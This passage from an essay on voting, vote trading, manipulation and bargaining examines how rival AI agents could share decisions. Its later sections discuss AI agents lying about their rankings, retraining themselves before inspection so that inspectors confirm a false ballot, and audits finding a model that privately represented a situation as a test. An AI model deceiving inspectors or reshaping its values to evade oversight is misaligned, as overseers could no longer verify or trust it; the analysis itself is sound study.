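Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, proved that a trade of this kind always implies a cycle, like the one between X, Y and Z, when there are two issues with two alternatives each. Miller, in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, gave a shorter proof for any number of issues. The proof assumes simple majority rule, an odd number of voters, no ties in anyone's ranking of packages, and separable preferences, which means that a voter's position on one issue doesn't depend on what happens with the others.

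The proof starts with the package that results when everyone votes honestly on each issue. Any other package settles at least one issue against the majority's wishes. Reversing only the decision on that issue gives a package that a majority prefers. So every package except the one produced by honest voting loses to some other package.

Now suppose a majority of voters would all gain by trading votes to replace the honest package with another, as X and Y did. Then the honest package loses as well. Because the list of packages is finite, if we keep moving from each package to one that beats it, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

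It follows that the honest package is the only possible Condorcet winner, so trading can't produce one that separate votes wouldn't. Thomas Schwartz's *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading* (1977) reaches the same conclusion in a more abstract model and adds that trading can "perversely" lead away from an unbeaten outcome. Koehler's *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* makes the stronger claim that the conditions for vote trading and for cycles are logically equivalent. Miller is more careful about whether cycles imply vote trading. The honest package might beat every other package while the packages below it form a cycle, and then no majority has a reason to trade.

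The theorem is about preferences, so a ban on trading wouldn't remove the cycle. X and Y would still prefer passing both measures to passing neither, but they couldn't trade votes to pass them.

Separability is the assumption most likely to fail for moral theories. It fails in the example of the charity, where honest voting would approve all three projects and bankrupt it, so any deal to drop one project helps everybody.

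### How profitable trades can hurt everyone

A trade also affects people who take no part in it. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that these side effects can outweigh all the traders' gains. In their example, which Casella and Macé reproduce, three parties with one vote each consider six proposals. The numbers below are the value each party places on passing each proposal, and a proposal that fails is worth 0.

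| Proposal | Value to party 1 | Value to party 2 | Value to party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| D | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| E | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Every proposal has two supporters, so without trading all six pass and each party gets 2. But party 2 badly wants to defeat B, and party 3 badly wants to defeat A. Party 2 gives party 3 its vote on A in exchange for party 3's vote on B, and both proposals fail. Two similar trades follow.

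| Stage | Proposals that pass | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parties 2 and 3 trade on A and B | C, D, E, F | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parties 1 and 2 trade on C and D | E, F | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Parties 1 and 3 trade on E and F | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, each trader gets rid of a proposal worth −4 to it and loses one worth 2, for a net gain of 2. The third party loses two proposals worth 3 each. By the end, every party has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, so it is worse off than if nobody had traded. Refusing to trade wouldn't have protected party 1, because its total was already −4 before it first traded.

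Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but that systematic trading may produce this paradox. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can also occur when decisions require unanimity.

An agenda-setter can cause a similar loss without any explicit trades. Casella and Macé report an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three projects, each worth 3 to a different voter and −2 to the other two. All three fail in separate votes. The agenda-setter cuts every project in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Each bill is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to two voters, so it passes. Together the bills enact all three projects in full, which leaves every voter with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

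### When trading stops

One trade changes which other trades are profitable, so it isn't obvious that trading ever ends. Riker and Brams suspected that it would end only under tight restrictions. In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that votes are like paper ballots. A ballot's new owner decides how to cast it, and nobody can cancel a trade alone. Casella and Palfrey also assumed that voters are short-sighted and accept any trade that would help them if the vote took place immediately.

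This assumption changes what happens with X, Y and Z. After their swap, X has two of the three ballots on measure a, and Y has two of the three on b. X can't go back on the deal because it no longer has a ballot on b. X and Z would still prefer a alone, but they have only Z's ballot on b, which can't defeat it. Trading stops and both measures pass, which is Z's last choice, even though the majority preferences are still cyclical.

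Casella and Palfrey proved that trading between pairs always stops if voters exchange only the votes they need to change a result. In each swap, both traders give up votes on issues that matter less to them and get votes on issues that matter more. In Riker and Brams's example, every trader gives up a vote on a proposal worth 2 to them and gets one on a proposal worth −4. The supply of votes is limited, so such swaps can't continue forever. The proof uses numerical values, but any values that match the voters' rankings of packages will work, so the result also covers delegates who have only ordinal preferences.

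Larger groups can trade in circles if the deals happen in certain orders, but some sequence of trades always leads to a stopping point. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening next, trading eventually stops with probability 1. These results don't require voters to start with equal numbers of ballots, so they also apply to a parliament with seats in proportion to credence.

Vote trading can stop at an outcome that leaves every trader worse off. In Riker and Brams's example, the three parties can end up with 0 each if only pairs can trade. If all three can also trade together, they won't stop there, because they can reverse their trades and get 2 each. The same pairwise trades then become profitable again. Casella and Palfrey proved that when everyone can join a trade, any outcome at which trading stops is Pareto optimal.

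That guarantee does not protect parties left out of a deal. Suppose parties 2 and 3 make a second trade, on C and F. Then only D and E pass, which is worth 5 each to parties 2 and 3 and −8 to party 1. No further trade can benefit all its participants, so trading stops there, and the outcome is Pareto optimal. Delegates for two moral theories who traded only with each other could leave a third theory worse off in the same way.

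Trading also doesn't always reach a Condorcet winner when one exists. It does if there are only three voters with one vote each, because any two of them form a majority and no majority wants to leave the Condorcet winner. It also does with any odd number of voters if there are only two issues. Casella and Palfrey found a counterexample with five voters and three issues. In their example, voting on each issue separately passes A, B and C, and this package beats all seven others.

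| Voter | Value of A, B and C together | Value of C alone | Value of A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | −7 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Voters 2 and 3 first trade votes on A and B, so that only C passes. Voters 4 and 5 respond with a trade that restores all three proposals. Voters 1 and 3 then trade votes on B and C, so that only A passes, and trading stops. Three of the five voters would prefer the original package of all three proposals. Voter 2 made the first trade to improve on a value of −2 but ends up with −7.

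Casella and Palfrey also modelled voters who, unlike voter 2, judge each trade by where the whole series will end, and the results were worse. Sometimes no series of trades leads to a stopping point. Such voters also never trade their way to a Condorcet winner. The only package that can be a Condorcet winner is the one they started with, and nobody gains from a series of trades that ends where it began.

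### Vote trading in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested the theory on 85 Columbia University students in committees of five. Committees voted on two issues in one task and on three in the other two. Each participant could see how many points every member would earn from winning each issue, and the points were worth money. Participants started with one vote per issue and had two or three minutes to trade, with extra time after each deal. Anyone could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another. When somebody accepted, the person who made the offer saw how the trade would change the results and could still refuse it. When trading ended, the computer cast all the votes according to their owners' interests.

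| | Two issues | Three issues, first task | Three issues, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended with no profitable trade left | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that immediately benefited both traders | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| The same figure if people traded at random | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The participants mostly stopped trading when the theory predicts, and over 80% of rounds ended at most one trade away from a stopping point. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because many careless trades also end trading. Once a proposal has votes to spare, no single vote can change its result. In the two-issue task, a single random trade has at least a 30% chance of leaving no profitable trades.

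The theory did better at predicting who would end up with votes. It predicted that a type of participant would gain votes on an issue in 14 cases and lose them in 15. The averages moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases.

But most trades weren't the ones the theory describes. More than 40% of trades changed nobody's payoff. People often collected votes on the issues they cared about most, even when the extra votes made no difference, perhaps to protect themselves against later trades. This made results hard to overturn. In all three tasks, the most common result was the same as without trading, although the theory predicted a different result in one of them.

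Participants weren't good at looking far ahead either. In the three-issue tasks, only 4% and 6% of trades left both traders better off after all trading had finished, while 12% and 14% left both worse off. The software carried out every exchange, so the experiment didn't test whether people would keep their promises.

### Spending votes from a budget

Storable votes let delegates save votes for the decisions they care about most, which provides much of the benefit of vote trading without requiring a trading partner. Casella (2005) names vote trading and cumulative voting, where a voter can give several votes to one candidate, as the two ideas most similar to storable votes.

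Suppose X, Y and Z have two votes each to divide between measures a and b. If X casts both votes for a, Y casts both for b and Z casts one against each, both measures pass by two to one. X and Y reached the same package by trading, but here neither has to make a promise that could be broken. But if Z instead casts both votes against b, then b ties at two votes each and a passes unopposed. X can then move one of its votes from a to oppose b, so that a passes by one to nothing and b fails by three to two. This is X's favourite package, so parties with a budget of votes still have to guess how the others will vote.

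Those guesses make the method hard for ordinal delegates. A delegate with one vote left might have a 60% chance of deciding a minor issue with it, or a 30% chance of deciding a major one. If it maximises expected value, it should save the vote for the major issue only if that issue matters more than twice as much. Its ranking of the four possible packages shows which issue matters more, but not whether it matters more than twice as much. Casella and Palfrey note that their theory of trading uses only rankings, whereas models of storable votes assume von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

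If delegates had money as well as votes, they might sell votes to one another, but Casella and Macé explain why an ordinary market for votes fails. Suppose Ann and Alex favour a proposal that is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, while Bob would pay up to 30 to stop it and needs only one of their votes. At a price of 11, Alex is willing to sell. But once Alex sells, Ann's vote can no longer save the proposal, so she wants to sell too, and there are two sellers for one buyer. Both also want to sell at any price above 12, and neither does below 10, so no price makes supply equal demand.

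Quadratic voting avoids this problem by having voters buy votes from the organiser, who then shares out the revenue. Buying v votes costs v², so each additional vote is more expensive than the last. Suppose winning is worth x to a voter and each vote raises the chance of winning by p. The voter then chooses v to maximise

pxv − v²

and the best choice is v = px/2. Someone who values winning three times as much buys three times as many votes and pays nine times as much. If p is the same for everyone, the side with the greater total value gets more votes and wins.

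This is the weighted sum again, with money as the common unit. Casella and Macé report that the method did significantly better than majority voting in a laboratory test by Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang, and that 90% of groups chose it over majority rule after trying both. But the proofs of its efficiency mostly concern large electorates. In a parliament of three or four parties, the effect of an extra vote depends heavily on what the others do. The method also measures willingness to pay, so richer agents have more influence.

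Each moral theory's delegate could receive a budget of credits, instead of money, to spend on votes across several issues, where casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. Suppose a delegate has 90 credits and expects a vote to have the same effect on either of two issues. If one issue matters three times as much as the other, the delegate should cast nine votes on it and three on the other, which uses 81 + 9 = 90 credits. If the issues matter almost equally, the delegate should cast between six and seven votes on each. The delegate of an ordinal theory that only ranks the issues by importance can't choose between these ballots. Storable votes would be easier for this delegate in this case, because each vote uses the same amount of the budget and they should all go to the more important issue.

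Adding more issues can help ordinal delegates somewhat. If a delegate would give up two equally minor issues to win one major issue, and its values for separate issues are additive, then the major issue matters more than twice as much to it as either minor one. A delegate with one vote left then knows to save it for the major issue, but this comparison still doesn't determine how to divide the 90 credits.

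## False rankings and control of the option list

Rival agents usually have to rely on one another's reports of what each issue is worth to them, whereas the traders in Casella and Palfrey's experiment could see those values. Philosophers of moral uncertainty can ignore the risk of false reports because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, a person already knows how each of their theories ranks the options. Newberry and Ord also stipulate that the delegates never learn how the winner is really chosen, and they suggest a similar stipulation for delegates who might misreport their preferences. But a rival AI agent can lie about its ranking, and it will want to know the voting rule before it agrees to take part.

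### A lie that pays, and the reply to it

Suppose an agent with 60 of 100 votes ranks A > B > C > D, and an agent with the other 40 ranks B > C > D > A. They use the Borda rule, which gives each option one point per vote for every option ranked below it.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents are honest | 180 | **240** | 140 | 40 |
| The larger agent reports A > D > C > B | **180** | 120 | 140 | 160 |
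| The smaller agent also lies, reporting D > B > C > A | 180 | 80 | 100 | **240** |

If both agents vote honestly, B wins. It is the smaller agent's favourite and the larger agent's second choice. The larger agent can get A instead by moving B to the bottom of its ballot. But this lifts D to second place on that ballot, and the smaller agent, which prefers D to A, can respond by putting D first. D then wins, although both agents prefer B to D.

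Whatever ballots the two agents cast, at least one of them could get a better result by changing its own. Whatever the smaller agent reports, the larger one can elect A by putting A first and listing the rest in the reverse of the smaller agent's order. But if the larger agent puts A first, the smaller one can always elect the option ranked second on that ballot. So A wins if the smaller agent has to vote first, but if the larger agent has to vote first, it can do no better than an honest ballot, which lets the smaller agent elect B.

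### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that nearly every voting rule has this weakness. As Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, it covers any rule that always picks exactly one winner, without using chance, from three or more options, and that accepts every possible ranking. Such a rule must have at least one of these defects:

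- **It is dictatorial:** the same voter's favourite wins every time.
- **It is imposing:** some option can never win, however people vote.
- **It is manipulable:** a voter can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false ranking.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived this result from a more general theorem about games, so agents can't avoid the problem by replacing ballots with rounds of offers and replies.

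Majority voting between two unequal agents avoids manipulation because it is a dictatorship. The larger agent gets A whatever the smaller one reports, so neither has a reason to lie. The Borda rule can elect B because it counts where the larger agent ranks B, so the larger agent gains by misreporting that rank.

With three agents, majority-based rules become manipulable too. Suppose the three views in the hiring case were rival agents. With honest ballots, the Borda rule, the Simpson–Kramer method and the plurality-weighted Borda rule all elect C, the last choice of the 30-vote agent that ranks A > B > C. If this agent reports B > A > C instead, B has 60 first-place votes and wins under all three rules. The maximal lottery also changes, from a 20–40–40 chance of A, B and C to B for certain. Under the lottery, the agent gains from lying if it places B more than a third of the way from C to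 A on its utility scale. An agent without such a scale can't tell whether it gains.

Fallback bargaining, in which agents accept options further and further down their rankings until they agree on one, is manipulable even with two agents. Suppose one ranks A > B > C and the other B > A > C. If both are honest, A and B tie in the second round. The first agent can break the tie in its favour by moving B below C. If the second agent also moves A below C, the only option both accept in the second round is C, which both like least.

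Conitzer and Walsh list other problems with false ballots. They hide how popular an option was, which makes it harder to find a better one next time. They also give an advantage to agents that know more about the others, and everyone wastes effort working out how to lie well.

### When lying is pointless or hard

The theorem doesn't apply if only certain rankings are possible. Suppose three agents with equal votes want to spend 2, 5 and 9 million respectively on a project, and each prefers amounts closer to its ideal. If they adopt the median of the reported ideals, they spend 5 million. The agent that wants 9 gains nothing by claiming to want 20, because the median stays at 5. It could change the result only by claiming less than 5, which would move the amount further from 9.

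But agents choosing among packages or whole policies rarely have preferences this simple. Conitzer and Walsh add that rejecting ballots that don't fit the pattern would only force voters to lie.

Another possible defence is to make a successful lie hard to find. John Bartholdi and colleagues showed in 1989 that finding one is easy under the Borda rule if a voter knows the other ballots. The voter gives first place to the option it wants to elect, then fills each later place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. In the example above, the larger agent puts A first. Putting B second would give B 240 points, and putting C second would give C 200, both more than A's 180. D would get only 160 in second place, so D goes there. The same test puts C third and B last, giving the false ballot in the table.

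Other rules are harder to manipulate. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. For both rules, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty matters only when the list of options is long, because a computer could try all 24 possible ballots for four options, or all of the roughly 3.6 million for ten.

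### Winning by adding options

An agent that can add options to the list may not need to lie. Sophie's trolley case showed that innocently splitting an option can change the Borda result, and a rival can do the same on purpose. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 62 voters prefer A to B and 38 prefer B to A. If someone adds a clone of B that everyone ranks just below B, then B beats A by 138 Borda points to 124.

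Berker and colleagues prove that enough clones of B can overturn any lead A has over B, provided at least one voter prefers B to A. If B's supporters have a share p of the votes, they need more than (1 − 2p)/p clones. An agent with 10% of the votes would need nine, and an agent with 1% would need 99. To make the clones, B's supporters could simply add waste to B, a little more for each one.

In the 60–40 example, the larger agent could make A win without misreporting its ranking by adding two clones of A, meaning slightly worse versions of it. A would then have 380 points and B 320. The smaller agent could respond by adding clones of B. Each clone of A raises A's score relative to B's by 60 points, and each clone of B lowers it by 40. If both agents can add unlimited options, whichever adds options last can win.

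According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), cloning has some chance of making a losing option win under the Borda rule unless there is another option that every voter prefers to it. The chance depends on how voters rank the clones and may be small.

Under plurality voting, clones hurt an option by splitting its first-place votes, so agents would clone their rivals' favourites rather than their own. Nicolaus Tideman, the economist who introduced the idea of clones in 1987, recalled winning a grade school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tell this story in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* and note that clones are even easier to produce when the options are drafts of a text or AI systems.

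Some rules prevent clones from changing which group of similar options wins. The single transferable vote does this, but clones can still affect which member of the group wins. In one example, it elects one of two clones even though nine of the twelve voters prefer the other. This would matter to agents choosing between two versions of a treaty that differ only in who monitors compliance.

Composition consistency, the stricter condition that maximal lotteries meet, also restricts which clone wins. Ranked pairs meets it if a fixed voter's ballot breaks ties, but this gives that voter more influence than the others. The uncovered set meets it under one definition but fails even the weaker condition under another. The definitions differ only when some pairwise votes are tied, which could easily happen when agents have equal weights.

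Berker and colleagues also show how to repair any rule that treats options alike. The repaired rule treats each group of clones as one option, picks the winning group, and then chooses within it. In the example with 62 and 38 voters, the repaired Borda rule would group B with its clone and elect A.

But this repair identifies clones from the ballots, so an agent can hide them by reporting a false ranking. Suppose a single agent holds the 38 votes and adds two clones of B, B′ and B″. The larger side ranks A > B > B′ > B″. The smaller agent truly ranks B > B′ > B″ > A but reports B > B″ > A > B′. No group of two or three options now appears consecutively on both ballots, so the repaired rule finds no clones and uses the ordinary Borda scores. B wins by 238 points to 224. Giving each option a size before the vote, as MacAskill and colleagues propose, would prevent this, but the agents would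 have to agree on the sizes.

### Drawing a ballot at random

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. Gibbard extended it to such rules in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). He counted a rule as safe only if lying never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the voter's true ranking. This standard also protects agents without cardinal utilities, because they can tell from their ranking alone that honesty is best.

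The table applies three safe rules to the 60–40 example.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one ballot and elect its favourite | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw two options and hold a majority vote between them | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Draw one ballot and two options, and elect the one the ballot ranks higher | 30% | 40% | 23% | 7% |

The first rule is random dictatorship. The third chooses each option with probability proportional to its Borda score, which removes the incentive to lie. But it has a 30% chance of electing C or D, even though both agents prefer B to either of them.

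Gibbard proved that every safe rule is a random mixture of rules that each either use only one voter's ballot or always elect one of two fixed options. With three or more options, random dictatorships are the only safe rules that never elect an option that everyone ranks below another.

Random dictatorship never elects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Agents 1 and 2 would therefore get a lottery between A and C even if both valued B at 0.9 and would be better off with B. Gibbard showed that no safe rule can always avoid lotteries that are worse for everyone, unless it makes one voter a permanent dictator.

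These results assume that voters rank the options without ties. If the ballot drawn belongs to a delegate like No Pork, which doesn't mind whether Kira eats linguine or lentils, a further rule is needed to choose between them. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties remains both efficient and safe from lies, even by a much weaker standard of safety.

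Newberry and Ord's delegates can reach compromises because they bargain before the draw. Random dictatorship makes it safe to name one's favourite on the ballot, but delegates can still lie while bargaining. A delegate that values a compromise at 0.9 could claim to value it at only 0.5 and demand a better deal. This problem would remain even if delegates kept their promises, which the prisoner's dilemma over compromise votes gives them reason to break.

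The next table compares the main rules when there are three or more agents.

| Rule | Can a false ranking pay? | What does cloning an option do? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | Can make it lose |
| Borda | Yes, and the lie is easy to find | Can make it win |
| Single transferable vote | Yes, but the lie can be hard to find | May change which clone wins |
| Ranked pairs | Yes, but the lie can be hard to find | Nothing, if one voter's ballot breaks ties |
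| Uncovered set | It depends on how the agents choose among the permitted options | Nothing, under one of its definitions |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Nothing to the other options' chances |
| Random dictatorship | No | Nothing to the other options' chances |

### Reading an agent's ranking from the inside

AI agents that could inspect one another's code might not need to trust one another's ballots. Checking a ballot would be straightforward if the agent stored its ranking as a list, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of learned weights, and nobody can simply look up a ranking in them.

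Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, now focus less on decoding them completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at the AI company Anthropic.

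Partial inspection is already useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. A second model reconstructed the activity from the description alone, and the training rewarded both for accuracy. When they used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which its internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI investigators with this tool were better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

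So inspectors can sometimes discover things that a model doesn't disclose, but certifying a whole ranking is harder. With ten options, an inspector would need to know which option the agent would really choose in each of 45 pairs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description may be wrong. They also studied Anthropic's own models, whereas a rival might design its agent to mislead this kind of tool.

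Reading an agent's written reasoning is easier than examining its internal activity, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Inspectors therefore have more need to examine internal activity, and Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate the tools for doing so.

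To inspect an agent with the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a rival would also need the agent's weights, because the method builds both of its describing models from copies of the model under study. The agents would have to open themselves to inspection at the same time or use an inspector they both trust. If only the smaller agent in the 60–40 example opened itself to inspection, the larger one would know the smaller one's ranking and could still lie about its own to get A.

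Even unreliable inspection could deter lies if the penalty were severe enough. Suppose the larger agent values A at 1, B at b and D at 0, and expects its false ballot to elect A unless an inspector catches it. Taking away its vote would be no penalty, because the smaller agent would then choose B, which is also the result of honest voting. If the penalty is that D is chosen, and the inspector catches the lie with probability q, lying has an expected value of 1 − q, so honesty is better if q is greater than 1 − b. The chance of detection must exceed 10% if B is worth 0.9, and 50% if B is worth 0.5. If the larger agent has only a ranking, it can't make this comparison, so nobody can say what chance of detection would deter it.

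The larger agent could also retrain itself before the inspection until it really ranked A > D > C > B. Even a perfect inspector would then confirm the ballot that elects A. The agent would lose little by doing this if A won, because A would still be its favourite. Inspectors could ask to examine earlier saved versions of the agent, but they would need to verify that these were genuine and that the agent hadn't changed its values even earlier, in anticipation of the vote.

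## Seats, exit and enforcement when the delegates are rival AI agents

Before rival agents can vote, they have to agree on how many votes each of them gets. In a moral parliament, a person's credence in each moral theory determines that theory's share of the seats. Rival agents need another basis for allocating seats, and each will want more of whatever they choose as that basis before the talks begin.

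### Where the seats could come from

Strength is the most obvious basis for allocating seats. Tomasik argues that shares in a compromise will roughly match each side's chance of winning a fight, because a side offered less would rather fight. He concedes that "might makes right" conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness, but sees no way to avoid it.

Future strength counts too, so an agent that expects to grow may hold out for a better deal. Waiting is risky, though, and Tomasik compares it to Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

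An agent can also have more bargaining power than its strength reflects. In another of Tomasik's examples, an AI that wants paperclips is twice as strong as one that wants staples, which suggests giving them two thirds and one third of the resources. But if paperclips can fit inside the staples, the weaker AI can offer to make its staples with paperclips inside in return for more than a third.

Agents could instead get seats in proportion to their resources, such as money or computing hardware. These are easier to measure than military strength, and accumulating them at least produces something useful. But a poor agent with a good army would have a share of seats smaller than its chance of winning a war, and might prefer to fight.

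Giving each copy of an AI agent one vote works badly, because agents can copy themselves. Suppose agent 1 runs as 60 copies and agent 2 as 40. Agent 2 needs only 21 more copies to outvote agent 1, which can respond by making more copies of its own. They stop when they run out of hardware. Each agent's seats then depend on how much hardware it has, and both have filled their hardware with voters instead of using it for something they value.

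Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They suggest that limiting the political power of illegal copies would reduce the incentive to make them. This would require finding the copies, and one of their ideas is a digital inspector that searches private computers, reports whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of everything else.

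Each set of values could also get one vote, however many copies hold it. An agent would then gain nothing by copying itself, but it could gain votes by splitting into agents with slightly different values. Agent 2 could replace itself with two agents that disagree about something trivial, and together they would have two of the three votes.

The agents may disagree about which source is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that AI systems trained independently may follow incompatible norms for solving bargaining problems. If agent 1 demands 60% because it is stronger and agent 2 demands 50% because it considers them equals, their demands add up to 110%.

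### Arming before the talks

Seats based on strength give agents a reason to arm even if they never fight. Suppose two equally rich agents will divide a prize worth 100 in proportion to their spending on arms. If both have spent g, spending one more unit raises an agent's winnings by about 100/(4g), which is worth doing until g reaches 25. Each agent then gets half the prize, as it would have if neither had armed, but together they have spent 50 on arms.

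If arms determine only half of the division and the agents split the other half equally, each spends 12.5 on arms instead of 25. But an agent might then arm more heavily and fight instead of accepting its share. If war destroyed nothing, an agent could spend about 23 on arms and expect to net about 42, compared with 37.5 from the peaceful division. Fighting stops being profitable only if war would destroy at least about 7% of the prize.

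Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied the problem in a richer model. Two agents claim the same land, and each can use its labour to make either guns or goods. They compared three ways of dividing the land:

- **Split the surplus:** both agents gain equally compared with fighting.
- **Equal sacrifice:** both give up the same amount compared with the most they could get without driving the other to war.
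- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** a rule that depends on both of these reference points.

If the agents are identical, each gets half the land under all three rules. But they arm most when they split the surplus, because guns directly improve what an agent would get by fighting. They arm least under equal sacrifice, which therefore leaves both better off. When the agents are very different, there may be no rule that is best for both. A follow-up, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, found that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but that at least one of the other two rules can support peace with none if the gains from trade are large enough.

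### How 60% of the votes becomes full control

Once the agents have their seats, the voting rule determines how much influence each seat carries. Agent 1 still ranks A > B > C, and agent 2 ranks C > B > A.

| Rule | Votes split 60–40 | Votes split 51–49 | Votes split 49–51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A | A | C |
| Borda | A | A | C |
| Proportional lottery without negotiation | A 60%, C 40% | A 51%, C 49% | A 49%, C 51% |
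| Fallback bargaining | B | B | B |

A side needs more than half the votes to win a majority vote, so Agent 1 wins every decision with 51 of its 60 votes, and the other nine make no difference. The Borda rule has the same threshold here because the two rankings are exact opposites.

The threshold also affects the incentive to copy. Under majority voting, agent 2 gains nothing from its first 19 extra copies, reaches a tie with 20 and gets everything with 21. In the lottery, 21 extra copies raise the chance of C from 40% to about 50%. Under fallback bargaining, they make no difference.

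With three agents, vote shares can be just as misleading. If the agents have 40, 35 and 25 votes, any two of them form a majority, so the agent with 25 votes has as much voting power as the one with 40.

If the larger agent has full control, it also decides matters it hardly cares about. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Its present-day example is the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries.

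Bostrom (2009) introduced the lottery to remove this "artificial 50% threshold". Rival agents would check the rules before joining, so they couldn't just pretend to hold the lottery, as Bostrom proposed. They would have to hold a real one and accept that it might pick A or C when both agents would have preferred B.

### What an agent could get by leaving

Unlike moral theories within a single mind, rival agents can reject the result and fight. Any rule must therefore give each agent at least what it expects from conflict, a condition economists call individual rationality. In one of Tomasik's examples, animal welfarists have a 20% chance of winning a struggle against deep ecologists. On a scale where victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, a deal must be worth at least 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists. With the trade-offs Tomasik assumes, Nash's formula gives them about 34 and 88.

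The more a war would destroy, the further a deal can depart from the balance of strength. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are dividing 100 units of a resource, agent 1 has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 10% of the resource. Agent 1 then expects 54 units from fighting and agent 2 expects 36. An equal division gives agent 1 only 50, so it would fight. An equal division becomes possible if war would destroy at least a sixth of the resource, because agent 1 would then expect no more than 50 from fighting.

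Agents that have only rankings need another way to compare peace with war. Suppose war has a 54% chance of ending in A, a 36% chance of C, and a 10% chance of ruin, which both agents rank last. An ordinal agent can safely prefer a peaceful result if it dominates this gamble, meaning that for every option, the peaceful result gives at least as high a chance of that option or one the agent ranks higher.

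| Peaceful result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain (majority voting or Borda) | Prefers it to war | Can't tell |
| A 60%, C 40% (proportional lottery) | Prefers it to war | Prefers it to war |
| B for certain (fallback bargaining) | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Only the lottery gives both agents a clear reason not to fight. To be sure that peace is better, agent 1 needs at least a 54% chance of A and agent 2 needs at least a 36% chance of C. That leaves at most 10% for the compromise, B, which is the same as the chance of ruin in a war.

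An important exception is a war so damaging that both agents would rather have B than win. Both then rank B above every possible outcome of war, so they can tell from their rankings alone that B is better than fighting, whatever the odds.

Tomasik and Forethought both find that incompatible goals limit what cardinal agents can gain from compromise. Tomasik notes that risk-neutral agents with completely incompatible goals gain nothing from replacing a gamble with a guaranteed split in proportion to their odds of winning, so they gain only by avoiding the losses from conflict. Forethought doubts that trade can achieve much between groups that always want more resources for incompatible uses, but it expects much larger gains when groups want different things. For example, people with ordinary values might keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians settle the other galaxies.

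A lottery, unlike a compromise, can also give the loser a reason to break the deal after the draw. Suppose the lottery picks C. Agent 1 must now accept its worst peaceful outcome or start a war that offers a 54% chance of A. If it has cardinal utilities, it will fight unless ruin is at least 5.4 times as far below C as A is above it. So agent 1 may have been right to accept the lottery and still do better by breaking the deal once it loses. If the agents instead choose B because both prefer it to war, there is no later draw to change either agent's mind.

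With three or more agents, a group may leave together. Suppose three equally strong agents are dividing 90 units, and any two of them would certainly defeat the third. If each gets 30, two can leave and take 45 each. The excluded agent can then offer one of them 50 and keep 40. Under every division, some pair gets less than the 90 units it could seize, so no division is stable.

### Threats that make leaving worse

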